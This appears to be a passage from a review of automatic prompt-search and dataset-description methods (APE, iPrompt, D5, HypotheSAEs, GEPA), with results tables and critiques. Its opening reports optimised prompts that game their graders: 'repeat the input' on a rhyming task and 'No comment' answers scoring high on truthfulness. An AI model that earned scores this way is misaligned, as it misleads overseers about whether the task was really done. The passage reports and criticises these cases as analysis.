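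APE was designed to find prompts that perform well, and some of its best prompts do so for the wrong reason. On a task called Rhymes, where the examples are pairs like "sing" and "ring", four of the five best instructions were to repeat the input word. These instructions scored almost perfectly because the grading accepted any rhyme and every word rhymes with itself. But they misdescribe the data, since "ring" does not repeat "sing". On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, some of APE's instructions scored very high on truthfulness by leading the model to answer "No comment".

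### Prompts carried over to other models

A true description should help any capable model, while a string that exploits some quirk of GPT-J should not. Singh and colleagues therefore took the prompts found with GPT-J and tried them on three other models. These are the accuracies, in percent, on the maths datasets:

| Model | Correct prompt | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
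| GPT-J (6B weights) | 54.0 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 16.3 |
| OPT (6.7B) | 12.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 8.4 |
| GPT-Neo (20B) | 76.1 | 54.4 | 23.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 76.0 | 62.1 | 40.8 | 28.4 |

AutoPrompt's strings trail iPrompt's by no more than ten points on GPT-J but by more than thirty on GPT-Neo. AutoPrompt's strings evidently depend more on the particular model that scored them, and readable text transfers better to other models.

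Transfer is still only indirect evidence that a prompt is correct. OPT did better with iPrompt's prompts than with the correct ones. On the Allen NLI tasks, GPT-3 reached 37.6% with the correct prompts but 11.7% with iPrompt's, so a stronger model could benefit from correct prompts, but iPrompt had mostly not found them.

### A prompt that beats the experts and explains nothing

Singh and colleagues also tested iPrompt on labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and financial news as positive, negative or neutral. They placed the prompt after the text and checked which label the model found most likely. For comparison they used prompts from PromptSource, a public library of prompts written by people. Accuracies are in percent:

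| Dataset | GPT-J, human-written | GPT-J, iPrompt | GPT-3, human-written | GPT-3, iPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | 27.0 | 79.3 | 39.6 | 57.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 58.9 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 77.4 |
| SST-2 | 58.4 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 82.4 |
| IMDB | 66.0 | 87.9 | 75.6 | 86.6 |

One of iPrompt's prompts for the IMDB film reviews, "To summarize this review!", did better on GPT-3 than every PromptSource prompt that used the same two labels.

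This prompt makes some sense as an instruction, since a one-word summary of a film review may well be "positive" or "negative". But it doesn't explain the dataset. It does not mention approval, opinion or the labels, and it would suit a dataset of reviews labelled "long" and "short" equally well. A person who had only this prompt would not know how to label the reviews. One of the human-written prompts, "The movie review in negative/positive sentiment is:", did worse even though it states what the labels are about.

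The other best prompts are no more informative. For SST-2, another set of film reviews, the best was "It is clear from the sentence that all three actors have something". For IMDB on GPT-J, it was "This movie needs to be put up on my profile as my". Singh and colleagues note that iPrompt often produces text resembling an example from the dataset. In these runs they had turned off the penalty for copying and allowed longer prompts, and both changes probably contributed.

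GPT-J's results with the human-written prompts are more worrying for the method. With no prompt, GPT-J scored 47.5% on the financial news, 59.2% on Rotten Tomatoes and 60.9% on SST-2. With the human-written prompts, which refer directly to sentiment, it did slightly worse on the two film datasets and much worse on the financial news. So the core assumption behind the ranking, that accurate prompts lead the model to better answers, failed on three of the four datasets. Singh and colleagues think that models of this size are sensitive to phrasing even among reasonable prompts. If so, the search on these datasets mostly found phrasing that works well with GPT-J.

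The abstract of the first version of *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) includes the claim that iPrompt's prompts match or improve on human-written ones for GPT-3. The abstract of the 2023 version omits this claim and emphasizes that the method works with small models and without gradients.

### Chemicals, proteins and the brain

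Dataset explanations are meant to teach us something new, so Singh and colleagues also tested iPrompt on scientific data. For the chemical and protein data, they used Galactica, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on scientific text.

The chemical data came from Tox21, which records whether compounds are toxic to each of 12 biological targets. For each target, the researchers gave the model compound names, each followed by "Yes" if the compound was toxic to that target or "No" if it was toxic to none of the 12. They counted a prompt as correct if it contained "tox". The top prompt contained it in 67% of runs, and the mean reciprocal rank was 0.83. A typical prompt was "Answer yes if the compound is toxic, and Otherwise answer NO". As a baseline, they ran the same search 36 times with the compounds and answers left blank, and "tox" never appeared.

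This baseline rules out the possibility that Galactica generates prompts about toxicity regardless of its input, but the chemical names alone could still be enough to suggest the word. Shuffling the "Yes" and "No" labels among the same compounds would have tested that. The prompts also contain no information about what makes a compound toxic or how the 12 targets differ.

The protein test was much harder, because the model received only the raw sequence of amino acids, often hundreds of letters long. One dataset contrasted proteins found in the cytoplasm (the interior of the cell) with proteins found in membranes. The other contrasted proteins that bind RNA with proteins that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. A relevant keyword appeared among the top 20 prompts in 83% of runs on the first dataset and 33% on the second, compared with 23% for the blank baseline. The margins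 of error for 33% and 23% overlap, so the result for the binding proteins could be chance. On the first dataset, the keyword was among the top five in only a quarter of runs, so a biologist who didn't already know the answer would usually have had to pick it out of a longer list.

iPrompt failed on another kind of comparison, between two sets of ordinary texts. With Galactica, its top prompt contained a keyword for 4.3% of these datasets, slightly less than the single-shot method's 5.2%. Many of the prompts were about the answer words and not about the texts, for example "sentence contains the word no".

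The brain-imaging trial had no correct answer to compare with. The data came from a person who listened to about two hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. For each voxel, Singh and colleagues fitted a model that predicts its activity from the words in the story, then took the 15 words predicted to excite it most. For the best-predicted voxel, the list included "sheet", "edges", "cardboard", "copper" and "steel". iPrompt, again with GPT-J, searched for a single word naming the category that the words in each list belong to. Across the 15 best-predicted voxels, the most frequent categories were material, color, surface, text and fabric.

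To judge these categories, Singh and colleagues had the language model estimate how well each one fitted the word lists of 10,000 voxels, then mapped the results onto the surface of the brain. Neighbouring voxels had more similar values than they would after shuffling. Since the method never used the voxels' locations, they took this as a sign that the categories reflect something real in the brain.

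A smooth map is weak evidence that the categories are right. Neighbouring voxels have similar activity, partly because fMRI blurs them together, so their models will tend to have similar lists of words. Almost any category computed from those lists, even a wrong one, would produce a smooth map.

Two iPrompt researchers later took part in a much better test. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) turned voxel models into short phrases such as "food preparation", then used a language model to write new stories in which each paragraph concentrated on one voxel's phrase. Three people read these stories in the scanner. If a phrase is right, its voxel should become more active during its own paragraph than during the others. This happened in 41 of 51 voxels, compared with about half expected if the phrases were worthless.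 The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, and the researchers estimated that the largest achievable increase for most voxels was 0.4 to 0.7.

The new experiments also showed that some phrases were true but not specific, which a map of smoothness could not have revealed. Three brain regions known to respond to places all responded to one another's paragraphs. Antonello and colleagues then searched for phrases that would activate only one region. They succeeded for two of the regions, with "location names" and, unexpectedly, "unappetizing foods". The phrase for the third still activated all three.

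### Newer models

Recent work has mostly rerun APE and the instruction induction tasks with models that are small by current standards. Cho and colleagues used Mistral-7B to write instructions and Gemma-7B to carry them out. APE's instructions scored 51.9 on average over the 24 tasks, compared with 33.7 for human-written ones. *Prompt-MII: Meta-Learning Instruction Induction for LLMs* (2025) trains a model to write a good instruction in one pass. Classification was better with its instructions than with APE's on average over 90 datasets, but they can run to 900 tokens. Both papers measure how well the instructions work, not whether they are true.

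Zhou and Ou come closer to iPrompt's aim in a small demonstration. They gave their sampler four English sentences with classical Chinese translations and started it from random tokens. Using a model with only half a billion weights, it produced a Chinese sentence meaning "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression." The sentence is readable, correct, and more precise than most of what iPrompt found in 2022, but it was the best of ten attempts, and the researchers had picked the task.

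*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) is a stricter test of whether models can state a pattern. It uses 48 invented rules. Each input has seven or eight attributes that can be low, medium or high, and the rule uses up to four of them, as in "yes if the second is low and the fifth is not high". Liu, Wan and Liu gave 100 or 200 examples to four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights, after checking that the examples were enough to single out the rule. The models then either answered new cases directly or wrote down the rule.

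The models were right 67% to 83% of the time when they answered directly. The rules they wrote gave the right answer 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. No model ever named exactly the right attributes, and the models typically listed nearly all of them. Each model's rules failed on 32% to 39% of the cases that the model had answered correctly without them.

Singh and colleagues found that GPT-J could not recover a description of a task it was unable to do. This result adds a second limit, because these models could often do the task and still not describe it. Liu and colleagues had the models state each rule without a search, so a ranking step like iPrompt's would have removed many of the bad rules. But ranking can only choose among the rules a model proposes, and a model that habitually includes every attribute will rarely propose the right one. The problem seems fixable,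 since a model with 7 billion weights stated 97% of new rules correctly after fine-tuning on similar ones.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the most capable models a harder test. It puts eleven models into 22 simulated worlds with invented laws of motion, such as a force that periodically reverses or particles that the model can't see. The model chooses experiments, looks at the trajectories, and submits a written explanation along with a program that predicts how particles will move. It passes only if the program is accurate on new particles and the explanation meets criteria that experts wrote and another language model applies. This is a far better check than looking for a keyword, because an explanation that only mentions the right topic would fail.

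As of May 2026, the strongest models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed in worlds where something was hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. It also improved less with extra rounds of experiments, which Wiemann and colleagues interpret as a tendency to fit the data without revising its account of how the world works.

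## How can the difference between two sets of texts be found and stated in words?

iPrompt did especially badly at comparing two sets of ordinary texts, where many of its prompts were about the answer words. Scoring a sentence by how well it works as a prompt invites this, because a sentence can push a model towards "yes" or "no" without being true of anything.

An alternative is to look for a property that each text either has or lacks, such as "mentions family". A person or a model can check one text at a time for the property, and it describes the difference well if it is common in one set and rare in the other. This format is more limited than a prompt. It can't express "add the inputs", for example, because that isn't a property that some inputs have and others lack. But it can answer many practical questions, such as how spam differs from other messages, or how the questions a model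 gets wrong differ from those it gets right.

### Proposing and verifying

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) splits the work between a model that proposes properties and a model that verifies them:

1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and pick out the texts it classifies most confidently. The sets may overlap, so a random handful of texts might not show the difference.
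2. Show GPT-3 five texts from each set and have it complete a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Repeat this with other texts until there are 60 hypotheses. Some rounds use only the most confidently classified texts, and others draw from the whole set.
3. Draw 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set. For each pair and hypothesis, ask a question-answering model something like "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" Then swap the two texts and ask again.
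4. Rank the hypotheses by how well the answers identify which text came from which set, and return the top five.

The swap in step 3 protects against a verifier that tends to say yes. If V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", a pair's score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1 + V(s, x_1, x_0) - V(s, x_0, x_1)\,\right]$$

where s is the hypothesis, x₁ is the text from the set it should describe and x₀ is the other text. A model that says yes to both questions scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

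GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so each attempt included only a few texts. The verifier has no such limit on the number of texts, because it processes one pair at a time.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described one of the classes. They rated the top five descriptions without knowing which system had produced them, and counted how often at least one meant the same, or nearly the same, as the human description.

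| System | Same meaning | Close | Share of 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13B weights), no verifier | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| Verifier added | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| Proposer also fine-tuned | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| Larger proposer (175B) | 31 | 10 | 76% |

The verifier helps a lot, as the ranking step does in iPrompt, but training the proposer for the job helps even more. The researchers had to make their own training data, so they collected 302 properties, had GPT-3 write texts with each one, and paid people to check the results.

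Some of the descriptions were better than the human ones. Researchers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system's description of the "objective" sentences was "is a plot summary of a film", and its description of the "subjective" ones was "is a quote from a film review". Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the dataset's creators had collected the sentences from those two sources. A model could therefore do well on SUBJ by recognising plot summaries.

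### Testing whether a difference is real

A later system, D5, uses a simpler score. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the *validity* of a property as the share of texts in set A that have it minus the share in set B. For example, if 70 of 100 reviews of one airline mention legroom and 20 of 100 reviews of another do, the validity is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A property scores 1 if every text in A and no text in B has it, and 0 if it is equally common in both sets.

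When the property is a yes or no, the pairwise score carries the same information as the validity. If we draw one review of each airline, only the first airline's review mentions legroom in 56% of pairs (0.7 × 0.8), and only the second's does in 6% (0.2 × 0.3). The other 38% are ties, which count as half, so the score is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. This equals half the validity plus 0.5, so guessing scores 0.5 instead of 0.

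A sample of 100 reviews can differ from another by chance, so the score needs a significance test. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} \approx 0.06$$

A validity of 0.5 is about eight standard errors above zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the shares were 30% and 25%, the validity would be 0.05, which is less than one standard error above zero and could easily be due to sampling chance.

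The test becomes unreliable when a system tries many hypotheses. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none. Out of 60 false hypotheses, about three will have a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also rejects many true ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass, for example to 10%.

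D5 proposes hypotheses from half of the texts and tests them on the other half, because correcting for multiple tests is not enough if a system uses the same texts for both. If the proposer happens to be given three complaints about legroom, it will propose legroom as a difference, and testing on the same texts would then count those complaints as evidence.

Zhong and colleagues ran D5 on 675 real comparisons and got 3,296 candidate findings. Having people check them all would have been too expensive, so they picked 21 and paid crowd workers about $1,500 to judge texts from the half of the data that D5 had not used. 13 of the findings passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% false discovery rate. Zhong and colleagues had deliberately picked findings that seemed likely to pass, so 13 out of 21 is not the system's success rate.

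The human check also shows how far a model's judgments can be trusted. D5 first scores each finding with a language model, on the half of the texts used for proposing. These are four of the 13 findings:

| Finding | Validity, model as judge | Validity, people as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's speeches on immigration, compared with Trump's, argue for "fair and just treatment" | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Trump's speeches refer to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.19 | 0.09 |
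| Reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mention lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 |

All four differences remain, but three shrink by half or more. Part of the drop is probably selection, since D5 keeps whatever scored best on the first half. The rest comes from disagreement between the model and the people. The model's p-value for the legroom finding was about 10⁻⁴⁵, but this covers only sampling error. It shows that the model answers "yes" more often for one set, and it would be just as small if the model were misreading the reviews in a consistent way.

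### Stating what the user wants to know

A property can have a validity of 1 and still be useless. If set A contains essays with high marks and set B essays with low marks, "achieves a higher score" separates them but doesn't describe how the writing differs. D5 therefore also receives the user's goal, such as "understand differences in writing style", and puts it in the proposer's prompt.

To test whether this helps, Zhong and colleagues generated 300 pairs of text sets, each with two known differences, one relevant to the goal and the other a more obvious distractor. For example, if the goal is to find a difference in topic, most texts in set A might be about sport and most in set B about art, while all of A is in English and all of B is in French. An answer counts as correct only if it is equivalent to the difference in topic.

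| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

Both additions help, most of all when combined. A verifier alone often selects the distractor, because the distractor is the clearer difference. Even the best version was right only about a quarter of the time, but this was with GPT-4 in 2023, and only the system's top hypothesis counted.

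On 100 of the real comparisons, the researchers rated 79% of the hypotheses as relevant when GPT-3 was given the goal and 52% when it wasn't. The raters agreed only moderately on individual cases, but each found the same effect. The effect also held with outside raters and other language models.

### Finding a direction first and naming it afterwards

In all of these systems, the proposer has to spot the difference by reading a few texts. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead first finds a pattern numerically, using the whole dataset, and then has a language model put it into words.

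The patterns are part of a statistical model. In an ordinary regression, a researcher chooses the features by hand and the computer learns a weight for each. Here the computer also learns the features, and each one is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of a given item. In a blog post about the method, Zhong gives the example of pictures posted on Twitter in 2020, with the predicates "contains a medical concept" (weight 5) and "shows athletes competing" (weight −2). The probability of a picture is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of its true predicates. Compared with a picture that has neither feature, a medical picture is therefore about 148 times as likely (e⁵), and a picture of athletes about 0.14 times as likely (e⁻²). If the weights can change from year to year, the same model describes trends.

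The weights are easy to learn, but a sentence, like a prompt, can't change in tiny steps. The method uses a stand-in that can. It starts from text embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text, and represents each unknown predicate as a direction, which is another list of the same length. The dot product of the direction and a text's embedding replaces the yes-or-no answer. Learning then goes as follows:

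1. Adjust the directions and weights by gradient descent until the model fits the data.
2. Sort a sample of texts by their dot product with one direction. Show the sorted list to a language model and ask what the texts near the end have in common.
3. Have a model check each suggested predicate on the texts. Keep the five whose answers correlate best with the dot products, and use the one that fits the data best.
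4. Find the least useful predicate in the set, fit a new direction in its place and name that one. Repeat this ten times.

A made-up example of step 3 has four texts and two suggestions:

| Text | Dot product | "Is about sport" | "Mentions a number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper saved a penalty | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| She won the 400 metres | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| The bank raised its rates | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
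| The senate passed the bill | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| *Correlation with dot product* | | 0.97 | 0.50 |

This step selects "is about sport." It resembles rounding a soft prompt to real tokens, except that it picks the sentence that sorts the texts most similarly, rather than the nearest embedding.

Zhong and colleagues tested it on five collections of texts that people had sorted by topic. They measured how well each learned predicate picked out the texts of a true topic using F1, which combines precision (the share of selected texts that belong to the topic) with recall (the share of the topic's texts that are selected). A perfect F1 is 1. Just asking a language model for predicates gave an average F1 of 0.27, while the full method reached 0.64. The score fell to 0.56 without the directions and to 0.53 without the repeated replacement.

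GPT-4 also compared the wording of the learned predicates with the true topics. Simple prompting scored 0.45 on this measure and the full method scored 0.57, a much smaller gap. The wording of the prompted predicates was nearly as close to the true topics, but they selected the wrong texts much more often, which is a good reason not to judge predicates by their wording.

In one application, the researchers compared two 2024 models using questions from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Llama 3 70B tended to beat Claude 3 Opus on open-ended or thought-provoking questions and to lose on questions that were technical or contained code. The website's maintainers had reached a similar conclusion by hand. The method is slow because a language model has to check every candidate predicate on every text. The method also returns some redundant predicates.

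### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes the search much cheaper. It is a network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a few active features, chosen from a large stock, and then rebuilds the original list from them. Researchers mostly use SAEs to read a model's activations, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies one to text embeddings in order to describe a dataset. The method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

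1. Train an SAE on the embeddings of all the texts, without using the labels. Individual features often turn out to respond to one recognisable concept.
2. Predict the label from the features with a Lasso regression, which penalises large weights so that most become exactly zero. Raise the penalty until only the desired number of features is left, for example 20.
3. For each of these features, show GPT-4o ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask what distinguishes them. Do this three times and keep the label that best predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

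The second step selects a feature, but the user gets a sentence, and the sentence may be a poor description of the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let the separation score S be the average label (between 0 and 1) of the texts where a feature is active minus the average where it is inactive, ignoring the sign. Define the score of a sentence in the same way, using the texts it fits. Then

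$$S(\text{sentence}) \geq S(\text{feature}) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{sentence does not fit}],\; \Pr[\text{feature inactive}])}$$

Here precision is the share of texts fitting the sentence that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also fit the sentence. Suppose a feature scores 0.5 and is active in 10% of texts, and the sentence also fits 10%. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the loss is at most 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the sentence scores at least 0.39. If both are 0.6, the sentence is only guaranteed to score at least 0.06.

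The separation score is similar to D5's validity but treats rare properties differently. If a property occurs in 2% of set A and never in set B, its validity is only 0.02. But if the sets are equally large, its separation score is about 0.5, because every text with the property comes from A, compared with about half of the texts without it. Restaurant reviews that mention food poisoning, for example, gave 2.3 fewer stars on average, but this property explained only 2% of the variation in ratings because so few reviews mention it. The finding is more important to a user who wants to know what ruins a visit than to one who wants to know what most bad reviews are about.

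Movva and colleagues compared four methods on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and GPT-4o-mini checked them on held-out texts. A hypothesis counted as significant if it helped predict the label in a regression with all 20, at a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The costs and times are for the speeches, at January 2025 prices.

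| Method | Significant, out of 60 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam (the 2024 method with directions) | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic (groups similar texts, then names the groups) | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC (prompts a model with labelled examples) | 20 | $11.02 | 9.6 hours |

NLParam and HypoGeniC cost this much even though the researchers gave them only 20,000 speeches, compared with 114,000 for HypotheSAEs. They may have missed some findings as a result, but at those prices it would be hard to avoid using far fewer speeches.

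The count of 45 somewhat overstates the number of distinct findings. For restaurant reviews, "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "complains about rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management" are counted as separate significant hypotheses, though most readers would consider them one finding. Predictive accuracy can also be misleading. HypoGeniC predicted the restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, partly by using hypotheses like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates a low rating.

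### Ready-made features

HypotheSAEs trains a new SAE for each dataset. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing SAE that was trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and has about 61,000 already labelled features. Llama processes every text, and a program records which features become active. To compare two datasets, the method subtracts each feature's frequency in one from its frequency in the other. A language model then relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and summarises them.

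Jiang and colleagues used this to compare the answers of different chatbots. Grok 4, a model from 2025, clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Another language model checked every answer for these properties. On average, the SAE's hypotheses had larger confirmed differences than those from a language model that compared the answers directly, and the direct comparison cost two to eight times as much. The SAE saves the most when there are many datasets to compare, because Llama has to read each text only once.

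The features come from Llama, which is used only to read the texts. The finding about Grok 4 therefore describes its answers and gives no information about what happens inside Grok 4 when it writes them.

These results seem to conflict with earlier studies in which SAEs did worse than much simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that those studies tested whether an SAE can detect a concept the researcher has already named, such as mentions of dogs, and that for this task it is better to ask a language model directly. An SAE is useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it supplies thousands of candidates at once. This fits HypotheSAEs, in which the SAE finds the concept and a language model checks it. Still, the evidence for the argument is thin, since it relies on two successes, one of which is HypotheSAEs, by the same two lead authors.

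Testing thousands of candidates also makes the multiple-testing problem much worse. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of an experiment that affects 100 out of 10,000 concepts in people's written answers. Even if testing each concept at the 5% level detects all 100, it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so about 83% of the discoveries are false.

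Carlson's solution allows a few false discoveries but controls the probability of making k or more, where the researcher chooses k. It also accounts for the fact that many features tend to appear together. The SAE was trained on other data, so the texts under study do not influence which concepts the program tests. However, the test selects numbered features, which a language model names only afterwards. Each name needs its own check on separate texts, since the language model can wrongly describe a real difference.

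### Differences with another explanation

HypotheSAEs found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker in the congressional speeches, which date from 2005 to 2007. Republicans controlled both chambers then, and the majority party handled most of the scheduling. The difference is real, but it probably reflects which party was in charge rather than what Republicans believed.

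In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) let the user name covariates in advance, which are further facts about each text, such as its date or whether it concerns procedure. The aim is to find differences that hold among texts with the same covariate values. They mention earlier work in which talk of national parks predicted a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

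Suppose, for example, that 80 of party A's 100 speeches come from states with parks, but only 20 of party B's 100 do. Half of each party's speeches from those states mention parks, and no speeches from other states do. Then 40% of A's speeches and 10% of B's mention parks, so the validity is 0.3, even though the two parties mention parks at the same rate within each kind of state.

Differences between A and B can also cancel out across periods. If a property is true of 60% of A and 20% of B before 2011, and of 20% of A and 60% of B afterwards, the overall shares are equal when the periods are equally large. A search that ignores dates will then miss both differences.

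Xu and colleagues start from HypotheSAEs and change only the selection step. One version gives rare groups more weight and subtracts the group average from each feature and label, so that only differences within a group count. The other version adds features that are active only when both the original feature and the covariate are present, which allows a difference to change direction depending on the covariate.

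Two versions of the Lasso, one that subtracts group averages and one with combined features, were tested on sets of bill summaries with known differences. When the relevant topics were rare in one of the sets, subtracting group averages gave an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary Lasso. Prompting a language model directly gave less than 0.10, even when the prompt listed each text's covariates. When the difference changed direction over time, the version with combined features reached 0.58 and the ordinary Lasso 0.36, while subtracting group averages did not help. To choose a version, the user therefore has to know in advance which kind of problem to expect.

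Experts rated how helpful the hypotheses were on real speeches and transcripts of maths lessons. Those that only the new method found averaged 3.10 out of 5, and those that only the Lasso found averaged 2.50. These averages cover five hypotheses per method, so they are weak evidence. The new method also can't correct for a factor the user has not thought of.

### Causes, and what a model relies on

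A difference that remains after controlling for every known covariate may still not be the cause of the label. Zhong and colleagues make this point about their finding that women's accounts of happy moments mention family more often. Women might mention people of all kinds more often, in which case family would have no special role.

A randomised experiment shows the effect only of what was randomised. In one of Carlson's examples, researchers give a random half of the participants access to a language model for a writing task. If a concept then appears more often in that half's writing, access caused the increase. The headlines in Movva and colleagues' data also come from experiments, in which a website showed random visitors different headlines for the same article. Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked got more clicks. But the website randomised whole headlines, which differ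 in many ways, so the extra clicks could be due to something else these headlines have in common. To isolate the effect of mentioning surprise, one would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it.

An accurate description of how two sets of texts differ also doesn't show whether a model trained on them uses that difference. In their 2022 paper, Zhong and colleagues compared two classes in MNLI, a dataset where the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Their system reported that the contradicting sentences contained more negative statements. A model could use this as a shortcut and predict a contradiction whenever "not" appears, and earlier research had found that some models do. But the description would be just as accurate if every model ignored the shortcut.

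The researchers also trained a classifier on a dataset of spam text messages, for which the system had reported that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". They then gave the classifier ten messages from their own research correspondence that contained links, and it classified all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it classified all ten as legitimate. This is direct evidence that the classifier relies on links, because nothing else in the messages had changed. The system's description of the dataset could not have shown this alone, since a different model trained on the same messages might rely on something else that is common in spam, such as phone numbers.

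## Can a long, optimised prompt serve as a readable rulebook for a classifier?

The spam classifier's trainers needed an experiment to find out that it relied on links, because what it had learned was in its weights. If a model instead classifies messages by following written instructions, those instructions are a natural place to look for an explanation. iPrompt's prompts were mostly limited to six tokens, which is too short to explain much. Newer models can follow pages of instructions, and can also write them by reading misclassified examples and revising the prompt.

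### Criticism in place of gradients

Researchers often compare this process to training and call the written criticism a "textual gradient", because it suggests how to change the prompt, as a gradient does for the weights. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, break the method into three requests to a language model:

1. Here are a question, the model's answer and the correct answer. How should the answer change?
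2. Here are that criticism and the current prompt. How should the prompt change to get a better answer?
3. Rewrite the prompt accordingly.

Many methods then test the new prompt on separate examples and keep it only if it does better.

Melcer and colleagues tested whether training on wrong answers produces bad prompts, as it should if the comparison with gradients is accurate. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations. Replacing the correct answers with wrong ones caused no significant drop in test accuracy on any of the three, although their tests could have missed small effects. They think the criticism mostly improves general features, such as the format of the answer, and rarely draws on particular questions. If so, these prompts explain little about the dataset.

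One of the best prompts found by Melcer and colleagues included a false rule, that the logic puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The model has to work out who is lying in these puzzles, and the correct answer is occasionally "unknown". They traced the rule to a puzzle for which the model had answered "unknown" about all three people. A second model, acting as critic, wrongly answered that all three were telling the truth, and the next revision of the prompt turned this into a general rule. The rule helped because the model gave up too easily. Prompts based on the correct answers usually had more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches first, but the model often followed it only partly and still gave up. The false rule is therefore a bad explanation of the puzzles, though it is a clue to this weakness in the model.

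### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written criticism with an evolutionary search. GEPA starts with a short prompt and two sets of examples, one for feedback and one for selection:

1. Score the starting prompt on every selection example and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few feedback examples. Record the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages.
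3. Show these records to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same few examples. If it does no better, discard it. Otherwise score it on every selection example and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average.

In step 2, GEPA picks a prompt at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which it is best. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three examples, B solves only the third, and C solves only the first. GEPA ignores C, because A solves everything C does and more, and picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. A search that always revised A would lose whatever allows B to solve the third example. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, always revising the best prompt raised the average score from 48.8 to 54.9, while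 GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3.

Across all six tasks, which include maths problems and questions that require several searches, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. Agrawal and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. It raised Qwen3 8B's average to only 48.9, despite using 24,000 runs per task compared with about 3,900 for GEPA. However, it did better than GEPA on one of the maths sets.

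Some of the resulting prompts contain real advice about the task. One, written for a system that searches twice before answering a question, recommends using the second search for whatever the first one missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the system should search for the region. The prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 62.0, so they can't consist mainly of tricks that work on one model.

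### Is everything the search learned in the text?

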